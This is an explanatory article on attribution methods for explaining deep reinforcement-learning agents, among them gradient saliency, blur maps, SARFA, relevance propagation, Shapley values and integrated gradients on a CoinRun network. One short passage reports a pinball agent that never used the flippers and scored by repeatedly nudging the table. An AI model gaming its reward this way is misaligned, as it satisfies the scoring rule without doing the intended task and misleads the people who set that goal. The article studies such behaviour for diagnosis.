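# Attribution methods for diagnosing and editing deep reinforcement-learning agents

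## What is a deep reinforcement-learning agent, and what would it mean to explain its action?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act. The network receives a description of its surroundings, such as one frame of a video game, and outputs an action. A programmer defines a reward, which is a number returned after each action, rather than labeling the right action. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that its actions bring more reward. The trained network is called an agent. Such agents have beaten champions at Go and controlled the plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor, but what they learn is stored as a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from a single weight why the agent chose an action.

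Attribution methods are meant to recover something like a reason for an agent's action. They divide the credit for one output of the network among parts of the input, or among features in the network's hidden layers. Researchers use them to find out what an agent responds to and why it failed, and sometimes to choose which part of the network to alter.

### Observation, action, reward

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the most distinctive features of this kind of learning. Rewards can be delayed because an action affects the next situation as well as the immediate reward, and the next situation affects all later rewards.

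Training aims at a large return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Two functions describe an agent. The policy gives a probability for every available action, given an observation. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from the current step onward if it follows its policy. Textbook definitions use the full state of the environment as the input to both functions, although many agents receive only part of it. In a deep agent, the value function is the network's estimate, which can be wrong.

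Actor-critic training learns the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) together. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes the policy more likely to choose that action in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. After training, the agent plays by sampling actions from its policy and no longer uses the critic.

### CoinRun

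*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built at OpenAI to measure how well agents play levels they have not seen before. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, chasms with lava at the bottom, and boxes that the character can walk past or stand on. Touching a hazard kills the character at once. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

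The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin, and the reward is always the same size. It earns nothing for progress and loses nothing by dying, so it learns about buzzsaws only because dying stops it from collecting the coin. This makes the value function easy to interpret. If the coin counts as 1, the value is the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it takes to reach the coin. Cobbe and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.999 and put the length of a well-played level at 50 to 500 steps. For an agent that is certain to get the coin, the value at the start is therefore about 0.95 in the shortest levels and about 0.61 in the longest.

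A generator builds each level from a number called a seed. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are more than four billion seeds, so an agent that sees new levels throughout training cannot rely on memorised routes.

The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture centred on the character, which usually shows only part of the level. A good jump depends on the character's speed, which a still picture does not show. Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades give the horizontal and vertical velocity. They also tried supplying several frames at once, and networks with memory, but agents learned fastest with the painted squares. The squares also make the agent much easier to explain, because a network without memory then bases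 each action on a single frame.

### From frame to action

The frame enters the network as 12,288 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The network is convolutional, which means its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, so the sum is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern. Negative sums are then set to zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and its activations across the whole picture form a channel. Each later layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's channels, so later layers can respond to larger and more meaningful things than a patch of colour. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to something identifiable, such as a coin. It often lies close to a single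 channel, but it can also be a mixture of several.

One small CoinRun network that researchers have studied closely has five convolutional layers with 16 or 32 channels each, followed by three dense layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The network outputs ten numbers. One is the value, and the other nine are converted into probabilities for the nine actions: left, right, down, three kinds of jump, and three buttons that do nothing. The value and the policy share all the hidden layers and have separate weights only at the output.

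### Which output?

An attribution always concerns one number that the network computes. In many methods, the shares of credit, which can be negative, must add up to the difference between that number's value on the actual frame and its value on a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black picture. An attribution drawn as a heatmap over the frame is called a saliency map.

The agent has ten outputs, so a request to "explain what the agent is doing in this frame" is incomplete unless it specifies which output to explain. Suppose the character is running right along a platform, with a buzzsaw just ahead and the coin visible beyond it, and then jumps. Someone might ask why it jumped, or why the value output is high, meaning that the agent predicts success. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two outputs could respond if an experimenter painted objects out of the frame.

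| Frame | Probability of jumping right | Value output |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Buzzsaw painted out | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Coin painted out | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The buzzsaw causes the jump but lowers the agent's value estimate, so it gets positive credit for the jump and negative credit for the value. The coin accounts for a good part of the high value but almost none of the jump, because the character would run right anyway. A saliency map of the value output would therefore be a misleading explanation of the jump, since it would highlight the coin instead of the buzzsaw.

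In early work described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), Greydanus and colleagues produced separate saliency maps for the policy and the value function of the same agent. Even a question about the policy alone can be ambiguous. Asking why the character jumped *rather than waited* is asking about the difference between two outputs. The agent also draws its action at random from the policy, so it will occasionally take an action that had a probability of only 5%. An attribution can explain why the probability was 5%, but not why that action was drawn.

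We can also ask what explains an agent's outcomes, meaning the return it actually collects, which is not an output of the network. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes outcomes from both the agent's behaviour and predictions of its return. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction the arrow points right, but the left and right routes are equally long. If the vehicle obeys the arrow when it can see it and otherwise picks a side at random, hiding the arrow lowers the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5, so the arrow gets 0.5 of credit for the turn. With a reward of −1 per action and +10 for arriving, the return is 8 either way, so the arrow gets no credit for the return. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The expected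 return there is 9 with the arrow visible and 4 without it, so the arrow gets credit for all 5 points of difference.

Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier uses of Shapley values (a rule from game theory for sharing credit) often failed to distinguish these targets and never explained outcomes. In CoinRun, the value output is a prediction, whereas the character reaching the coin is an outcome. To learn whether the buzzsaw's visibility helped the character get there, one has to let the game continue.

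### What an image classifier does not have to deal with

Researchers developed most attribution methods for image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a label such as "dog". A classifier is simpler to explain than an agent because there is only one picture and one answer to consider, and the person explaining it usually knows the correct answer.

An agent's actions change what it observes next. If a game character jumps one step later, every following frame differs a little, and after a second or two the character may face a different enemy from a different platform. The agent's policy also determines which observations occur at all, and therefore which cues occur together. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a vehicle following its policy reads only two signs, first one showing right and 10 miles, then one showing left and 2 miles. Across those two signs, the distance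 predicts the turn as well as the arrow does. Their preferred method fills in hidden information from the situations the agent visits, so it gives arrow and distance equal credit, even for a vehicle that ignores the distance. Beechey and colleagues accept this as a consequence of measuring what each cue reveals about the action, but the result will mislead a reader who takes it as a description of the vehicle's internal workings.

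A frame of CoinRun also does not come with a correct action, and several actions are often acceptable. Jumping now may be as good as jumping two steps from now, and three of the nine buttons are interchangeable by design. We can therefore seldom call the action in a single frame a mistake, as we can when a classifier labels a dog a cat.

The effects of a mistake may show up much later. A character that takes off slightly too fast stays alive throughout the jump and dies on landing. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, one careless push can make a level unsolvable while the board still looks playable. Working out which earlier action was responsible is called temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning how much an action influences an outcome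 from limited experience, with noisy and delayed feedback. Despite the similar name, this is a different problem from attribution, which divides the credit for a single output at a single step and does not cover earlier steps.

Researchers have mostly asked the same questions about agents as about classifiers. Saulières sorted the literature up to 2024 by what each method explains and counted 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. He suspects that sequences get little attention because of the influence of work on classifiers, where there is no need to explain them.

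### Present, influential, in control

When someone reports that an agent "uses" a buzzsaw feature, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature is present in the network. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations of a hidden layer. If the probe can tell where the buzzsaws are, the activations contain that information. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out, this does not show that the network depends on the information, since activations can carry information that no later computation uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this in language models. It compared models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset, where a linguistic property such as the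 tense of a verb could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. In CoinRun the buzzsaw is visible in the picture, so the early layers very likely carry some trace of it, whatever the agent does about buzzsaws.

A stronger claim is that the feature influences an output, meaning that weakening the feature while leaving the rest of the frame's activations alone changes the value or the probability of jumping. An attribution is a claim of this kind about one output on one frame.

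The strongest claim is that the feature governs behaviour over an episode, a whole run from the start of a level to its end. For example, the character might start running into buzzsaws without the feature. The feature's influence on single frames does not settle this. The network may have a second way of detecting buzzsaws, or the character may hesitate for one step and jump on the next, so a clear effect on the output may not change the result. A tiny effect on each frame can also change the result of the episode. An extra 1% chance per step of a fatal slip would hardly show in any one frame, but over 300 steps it adds up to a 95% chance of dying.

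In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested both ends of this scale on an agent that plays Sokoban. They first trained probes to predict from its activations, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would later step onto that square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board alone, which suggests that the agent, not the probes, had worked out these directions. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent takes the short route by default. While it played, they added the probes' direction vectors to its activations to push it towards the long route, and they counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level that way.

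For the agent's own path, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Random vectors of similar size worked around 30% of the time on average, with wide variation between vectors, so a random change is sometimes enough in these hand-made levels. For the boxes' paths, the success rate was 56% at the first layer, 73% at the second and 81% at the third. The probes had read the directions about equally well from all three layers, so Bush and colleagues discovered this difference in control only by playing the levels out.

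## How is an action traced back to parts of the observation?

Anyone with a copy of an agent's network can run it as often as they like, even on frames no game would produce, and inspect every number it computes. Methods for tracing an action back to the observation all use this access, but they measure different things, so they can produce quite different saliency maps for the same frame.

The methods start from one of two kinds of output. A policy network like CoinRun's gives each action a raw score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Other agents output an action value $Q(x,a)$ for each action, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ on observation $x$, and usually pick the action with the highest value. Most of the formulas work with either kind of score.

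### Gradients

The cheapest method is differentiation. For an output $f$ and an observation $x$ with pixels $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the gradient saliency (or Jacobian saliency) of pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would rise if that pixel alone got slightly brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* why one might read this as the pixel's importance. Close to the actual frame, the action value behaves like a linear function of the pixels, with the derivatives as its weights. Standard software computes all 12,288 derivatives for a CoinRun frame in a single backward pass, so a gradient map takes little more computation than running the network.

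A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. Suppose the value output is close to its maximum because the coin is in plain view. Dimming the coin a little may not change the output, so the coin's gradient is near zero, even though painting the coin out would lower the value a lot. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual frame.

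Gradient maps are also hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the fact that a gradient describes small changes to thousands of pixels at once, each by a different amount. These changes produce an image unlike anything in the game, and the network's response to it may have little to do with its response to balls and paddles.

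### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues instead blur the frame in one place and run the network again. For a frame $I$, a blurred copy $A$, and a mask $M$ that is close to 1 at position $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 over the surrounding pixels, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. They prefer a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and colours of its own. Blurring the ball in Pong just makes the network less certain where the ball is.

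They then compute two scores for each position, one for the policy and one for the value function:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u(I) - u(\Phi) \rVert^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(\Phi)\right)^2$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits and $V$ is the value output. The policy score adds up the squared changes in all the logits. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a particular alien while the agent was aiming, and the value map highlighted the alien when the shot was about to earn a reward.

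The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it must run the network once for every position it scores. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction of 80 by 80 pixel frames, which takes 256 runs per frame, or about half a million for an episode of 2,000 frames.

Squaring the changes removes their sign, so the value map cannot distinguish an object that raises the agent's estimate from one that lowers it. The maps can also miss information in the agent's memory, because these agents had a recurrent layer that carries information from earlier frames and the experimenters blurred only the current frame. In Pong, the maps showed hardly anything except the agent's own paddle while the ball was approaching. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. That may be right, but the ball's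 earlier positions were still in the agent's memory, so the map does not show that the agent was ignoring the ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that explanations based on saliency maps are often impossible to falsify, and recommended using the maps to suggest hypotheses.

### Painting out whole objects

Iyer and colleagues wanted maps of objects, since people describe games in terms of ghosts and pellets. Their program finds objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and noting where it fits. It then covers one object $o$ with the background colour and computes

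$$w_o = Q(x,a) - Q(x_{\text{without } o},a)$$

for the chosen action $a$. A positive result marks an object that raises the expected return, and a negative result marks one that lowers it. In the earlier example of the jump over a buzzsaw, the same subtraction on the value output gives the coin +0.08 and the buzzsaw −0.05.

Iyer and colleagues say the method needs $2k$ runs for $k$ objects, but storing the result for the original frame reduces this to $k+1$. A more serious drawback is that someone has to supply a template for each kind of object. The method gives no credit to anything without a template, so it cannot reveal that an agent relies on a cue nobody thought of.

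Object maps are also hard to interpret on their own. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object maps came from the same clip. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both blur scores and object scores pick up changes unrelated to the choice of action. In its chess example, White's best move is a bishop move that traps two black pieces. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so both earlier methods highlight the queen, although it plays no part in the trap.

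Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), compares scores before and after hiding a feature. It first applies the softmax function to the action scores and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls:

$$\Delta p = P(x,\hat{a}) - P(x',\hat{a})$$

where $x'$ is the altered observation. It then removes $\hat{a}$ from the list, rescales the remaining actions' shares to add up to 1, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between the new shares and the old ones. This is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero if they are identical. The saliency is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$:

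$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either of the values being averaged is low. A feature therefore scores high only if hiding it makes the agent favor the chosen action less relative to the other actions, and leaves the proportions among those other actions much the same.

Suppose an agent can jump, walk or shoot, and its scores for these actions are (2, 1, 0), so it jumps. The table shows what each method reports for four invented objects. For simplicity, we assume that blurring an object and painting it out have the same effect on the scores.

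| Hidden object | New scores | Blur | Object masking | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on a high ledge | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Enemy worth shooting | (2, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield that helps every action equally | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock about to hit anyone on the ground | (2, 2, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.39 |

Half the squared change is 0.5 whether the coin or the enemy is hidden, although only hiding the coin makes jumping less attractive. SARFA distinguishes the two cases. Without the coin, the share of jumping falls from 0.665 to 0.422, so $\Delta p$ is 0.243. Walking still leads shooting by one point, so $K$ is 1 and the saliency is 0.39. Without the enemy, the share of jumping rises to 0.705, so $\Delta p$ is −0.040. With $K$ at 0.937, the formula gives −0.08. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, so it makes sense to read a negative result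 as zero.

Part of the contrast with the blur score comes from the choice of units. Puri and colleagues write that score in terms of probabilities, whereas Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps. With probabilities, the blur score would already differ clearly between the coin (0.047) and the enemy (0.002). The shield would score zero, because lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the policy.

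SARFA gives the rock exactly as much credit as the coin, even though Puri and colleagues want low saliency for features that only change the appeal of *other* actions, such as a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move attractive. The rock is such a feature, since hiding it leaves the score for jumping at 2. It gets the credit because softmax produces the same probabilities whether one score falls or all the others rise by the same amount. Arguably the rock deserves some credit, because without it walking would be as good as jumping. Object masking gives it none, because that method only measures the change in the chosen action's score.

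Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each, with either no map or one of three kinds. Players solved 57% of the puzzles with no map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with blur-type maps, and 25% with object-type maps, so two of the three kinds were worse than no map. (The paper's text describes the object-type maps as marginally better than none, but its table contradicts this.) These results don't establish whether SARFA is accurate about the agent, because a map that highlights the pieces a good player would consider will help with a puzzle however the agent found the move.

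Puri and colleagues acknowledge further limits. SARFA works by removing features, so it cannot show that an empty square was important. Some removals are illegal, such as taking the king off the board. SARFA also hides only one feature at a time, so it ignores combinations.

### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the frame unaltered. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's portion among the units that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, state the aim as an equation:

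$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$. The relevances thus account for the output itself, whereas a gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change.

In the simplest version, unit $i$ receives relevance from each unit $j$ above it in proportion to what it contributed to that unit:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. If two units contributed 3 and 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 total 0.1, so the shares are 30 and −29. A common remedy, the αβ-rule, divides the positive and negative contributions separately.

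The rule also assigns no relevance to black pixels, because their value is zero, and most of the screen is black in many Atari games. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoid this by distributing relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixel's value. These fixes are reasonable, but they make the map depend on rules that the analyst chose, and the network itself does not determine which rules are right.

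Relevance propagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and it requires access to all the network's weights. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose it as their main method because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and it takes much less computation than repeated blurring. They repeated their key results with gradient and blur maps because there is no ground truth to show which method is correct.

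Because relevances add up, researchers can sum them over an object and track the total through training. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for an agent learning Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Early in training the ball and paddle gained relevance, and later the corners did, as the agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall. In a pinball game, their maps showed no relevance on the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent never used the flippers and scored by repeatedly nudging the table.

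### Shapley values

Hiding one thing at a time fails when two cues carry the same information. Suppose an agent jumps with probability 0.9 if it sees a buzzsaw or a warning sign, and with probability 0.1 if it sees neither. When both are in view, hiding either one leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other is still visible, so a blur map would be blank at both places.

Shapley values solve this by trying every combination. Let $v(C)$ be the output when only the features in a subset $C$ are visible. The credit for feature $i$, out of $n$ features in the set $F$, is

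$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

The bracket is the change from revealing feature $i$ when the features in $C$ are already visible. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. In the example, revealing the buzzsaw first raises the probability of jumping by 0.8, and revealing it second adds nothing. Its credit is the average, 0.4, and the sign's credit is also 0.4. The two credits add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

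What $v(C)$ measures depends on what one wants to explain. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition for each of the three targets that the road-sign example distinguished:

- To explain an action, $v(C)$ is the average probability of that action over all the situations the agent visits that match the visible features.
- To explain a value estimate, it is the average of the value output over the same situations.
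- To explain actual performance, it is the return the agent would collect if it had to choose its action from the visible features alone in the situation under study, and acted normally everywhere else.

The definition for performance credits the buzzsaw only for how much seeing it *in this frame* helps the agent, so the credit can be small even for an agent that would die if it never saw buzzsaws.

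Exact computation is infeasible for most agents because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Eight features have 256 subsets, and 36 features have about 69 billion. If each pixel of a CoinRun frame counts as one feature, the number of subsets has 1,234 digits. Each subset also requires averaging over the matching situations. Exact computation for performance is harder still, because it requires a separate return estimate for every combination of a situation and a subset.

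### What the approximations achieve

Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to predict both $v(C)$ and the credit for each feature. One network receives an observation in which impossible values replace the hidden features, and learns to predict the probability the agent would assign to an action on the full observation. Many full observations look the same once some features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of their probabilities, which is $v(C)$. Another network outputs a credit for every feature. It is trained on randomly drawn subsets to make the credits within each subset add up to $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$. A final correction spreads any remainder evenly across the features so that all the credits add up to the correct total.

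Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to compute exact values. For performance, the hardest of the three targets, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would matter for a contribution to a probability. The credits were also less accurate when the network learned them from an approximate $v(C)$ instead of an exact one. In a variant, they dropped the first network and replaced each average with one randomly sampled matching situation. This halved the training time and matched the accuracy they got with exact values.

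They also ran the method on action explanations in Mastermind games with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilized after roughly a million updates, regardless of the game's size. This shows that the method is computationally feasible at that scale, but its accuracy there can't be checked because nobody can compute the true values. In one position they inspected, the method credited the recent guesses that determined the code and gave almost no credit to an outdated guess and the empty rows. Their experiments cover only agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

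The alternative to training a network is sampling, which *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies to robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It treats each kind of input during each phase of a task as one block and reveals the blocks in random orders. With $L$ orders and $N$ blocks, this takes $L(N+1)$ evaluations instead of $2^N$. In a test game with known answers, 128 orders kept the average error below 0.03. With that many orders, sampling takes fewer evaluations than exact computation only when there are at least 11 blocks.

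*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends Shapley-based explanation to "multi-action" settings, in which the agent takes one action per step, chosen from 9 or 18 options. A predecessor method could handle only two. Qian and colleagues compress each frame into 16 features and compute Shapley values for those rather than for pixels. The features have no names, so a reader who learns that feature 13 mattered still doesn't know what the agent saw. They then train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent, without using the Shapley values to build it. Attributions were close to zero, as they should be, for an agent that had learned to press the same button all the time.

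### Learned masks

Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), train a network, VisionMask, to draw the saliency map directly. For each action $i$ it outputs a mask $m_i$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The masked frame is

$$x_i = x \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

where $r$ is a filler such as the game's background. Training pushes the masks towards several goals at once. The agent should choose its original action when it sees only what the mask for that action keeps, and the masks for other actions should steer it away from that choice. When the agent sees only what a mask *discards*, it should have no preference at all. A penalty on area keeps the masks small, since a mask that keeps the whole frame would otherwise be an easy solution.

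Once trained, VisionMask needs only a single run to produce a map for every action, including those the agent did not take. However, each agent needs its own VisionMask, so retraining the agent means retraining the explainer too. The explainer is also a neural network and can make mistakes.

Zuo and colleagues report that in Super Mario Bros. the agent chose the same action on 96% of frames masked by VisionMask, compared with 17% for both the blur method and SARFA. This comparison favours VisionMask, which was trained to keep the action unchanged, whereas the other two methods were not designed to produce usable masks. In a driving simulator, VisionMask and SARFA scored almost the same, at 98.1% and 97.6%.

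The choice of filler for hidden pixels also affected the results. Zuo and colleagues measured how quickly the chosen action's probability recovers when the most important pixels are restored first. The score was 67.5 with the game's background as the filler and 51.7 with black. Every method that hides part of a frame requires this choice, whether the filler is a blur, a background colour or an average over other situations.

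### Sensor readings and continuous control

Many agents take a list of readings as input, such as pressures or joint angles, instead of an image, and output a number such as a motor speed. Gradients and Shapley values work for these agents with little change, and they are easier to interpret because each input has a name. Methods that blur part of an image must instead replace a reading with a typical value or with values from other situations, because blurring a single reading is meaningless. SARFA does not carry over directly because its formula compares the chosen action with a list of alternatives, which does not exist when the action is a motor speed.

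Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, apply three methods to an agent that runs the compressors in a simulated factory air supply. One is the average size of the gradient for each input $j$ over $N$ sampled observations:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left|\frac{\partial \pi(x_k)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

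where $\pi(x_k)$ is the control signal. Gradients of this kind depend on the units. A pressure in bar has a gradient 100,000 times larger than the same pressure in pascals, so comparing inputs only makes sense once they are on a common scale.

Bezold and colleagues also write observations by hand, such as a series of pressures combined with rising demand forecasts, and check whether the compressors respond sensibly. They then compute approximate Shapley values at three levels of detail: averages over many observations, plots of an input's credit against its value, and breakdowns of single decisions. They conclude that system pressure and the demand forecast dominate the agent's decisions, and that readings from individual compressors matter less. An engineer can compare a finding like this with the physics of the plant, which is rarely possible with a heatmap over a game frame.

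Robots usually control several motors at once. One can compute a separate attribution for each motor, but the same sensor reading may raise one output and lower another, and no single number summarises both effects. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to handling several outputs together. It computes Shapley-type credits for the inputs of policies with several continuous outputs, and tests the approach on three standard control tasks. It also uses the credits in training to set how much weight each input gets when the algorithm measures how similar two situations are. Because the attribution then affects how the agent learns, it is less useful as an independent check on the agent.

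Beylier and colleagues studied simulated users with muscle-driven bodies, which receive both visual input and proprioception (information about the position and state of their own body). They added up the relevance within each channel to compare how strongly the agent depended on vision and proprioception, and identified agents that had overfitted to a redundant channel. They combined these totals with tests of behaviour because, in their view, an attention profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

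## How can attribution identify the features inside the network?

A saliency map shows which parts of the frame influenced the network's output, but not what the network recognised there. If a bright spot covers a coin next to a wall, the network may have responded to the coin, the wall, or just a patch of yellow beside a patch of brown. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about image classifiers, argues that pixels may be the wrong unit for attribution because the meaning of each one depends heavily on the others. It proposes attributing the output to the activations of a hidden layer instead. An analyst can then check whether a detector for floppy ears raised the score for "labrador retriever".

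In 2020 the team that built the small CoinRun network described earlier applied this idea to it. They chose a hidden layer, computed how much each of its activations contributed to the value output, and compressed these contributions into a few directions. They then labelled each direction from the frames that activated it most strongly.

### The network and the layer

The team trained the network for around two billion time steps with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm. The network's three dense layers have 256, 512 and 10 units. After every convolutional layer except 2a, a pooling step merges each two-by-two block of positions into one, so each position in later layers covers more of the frame.

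| Layer | Channels | Positions | Pixels that one activation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 16 | 64 × 64 | 7 × 7 |
| 2a | 32 | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 |
| 2b | 32 | 32 × 32 | 24 × 24 |
| 3a | 32 | 16 × 16 | 42 × 42 |
| 4a | 32 | 8 × 8 | up to the whole frame |

The team learned almost everything from layer 2b, whose activations detect objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. They found the other layers much harder to interpret. The earlier ones seem to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, and the later ones contain mixtures of object combinations.

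The objects are easy to find in layer 2b partly because the team modified an existing architecture, IMPALA, to try to make it easier to interpret without a noticeable loss of performance. They removed the connections that let information skip layers. They also made the pooling blocks tile the picture without overlapping, because overlapping blocks leave a grid pattern in the gradients. They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a block, with L2 pooling, which combines all four activations through their squares and gives smoother gradients. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to matter most. In the deeper network, the object detectors were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features.

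### Integrated gradients from a hidden layer

Let $a = A(x)$ be the list of all activations in layer 2b on frame $x$. There are 32 × 32 × 32 of them, or 32,768. Let $F$ be the part of the network above this layer, up to the value output, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The simplest way to give credit to activation $k$ is to multiply it by the gradient:

$$a_k \frac{\partial F(a)}{\partial a_k}$$

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this method, which estimates how much the output would fall if activation $k$ dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the activation falls. Because of this assumption, the method has the same weakness as pixel gradients and assigns zero attribution to an activation whose effect has levelled off.

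Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for network inputs, replaces this single gradient with an average. The CoinRun team applied it to layer 2b. They scaled all the activations down to zero together, then back up to their actual size, and averaged the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_k(x) = a_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

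Each activation in the layer is zero at $\alpha = 0$, half its actual value at $\alpha = 0.5$, and its actual value at $\alpha = 1$.

The credits add up exactly to the difference between the value output and its baseline. To prove this, define $g(\alpha) = F(\alpha a)$, the output when the layer is scaled by $\alpha$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_k a_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}(\alpha a)$$

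Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the credits. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$. Therefore

$$\sum_k \text{IG}_k(x) = F(a) - F(0) = V(x) - F(0)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this result completeness. The proof requires $F$ to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point of the path. They note that networks built from standard components, such as pooling layers and units that set negative sums to zero, meet this condition.

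### What the baseline and the path decide

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself. The CoinRun baseline instead sets all of layer 2b to zero, which gives a value output of the same order as its average during play. The credits therefore divide up the difference in value between the current frame and a roughly ordinary one, so the CoinRun researchers describe positive credit as "good news" and negative credit as "bad news" about reaching the coin.

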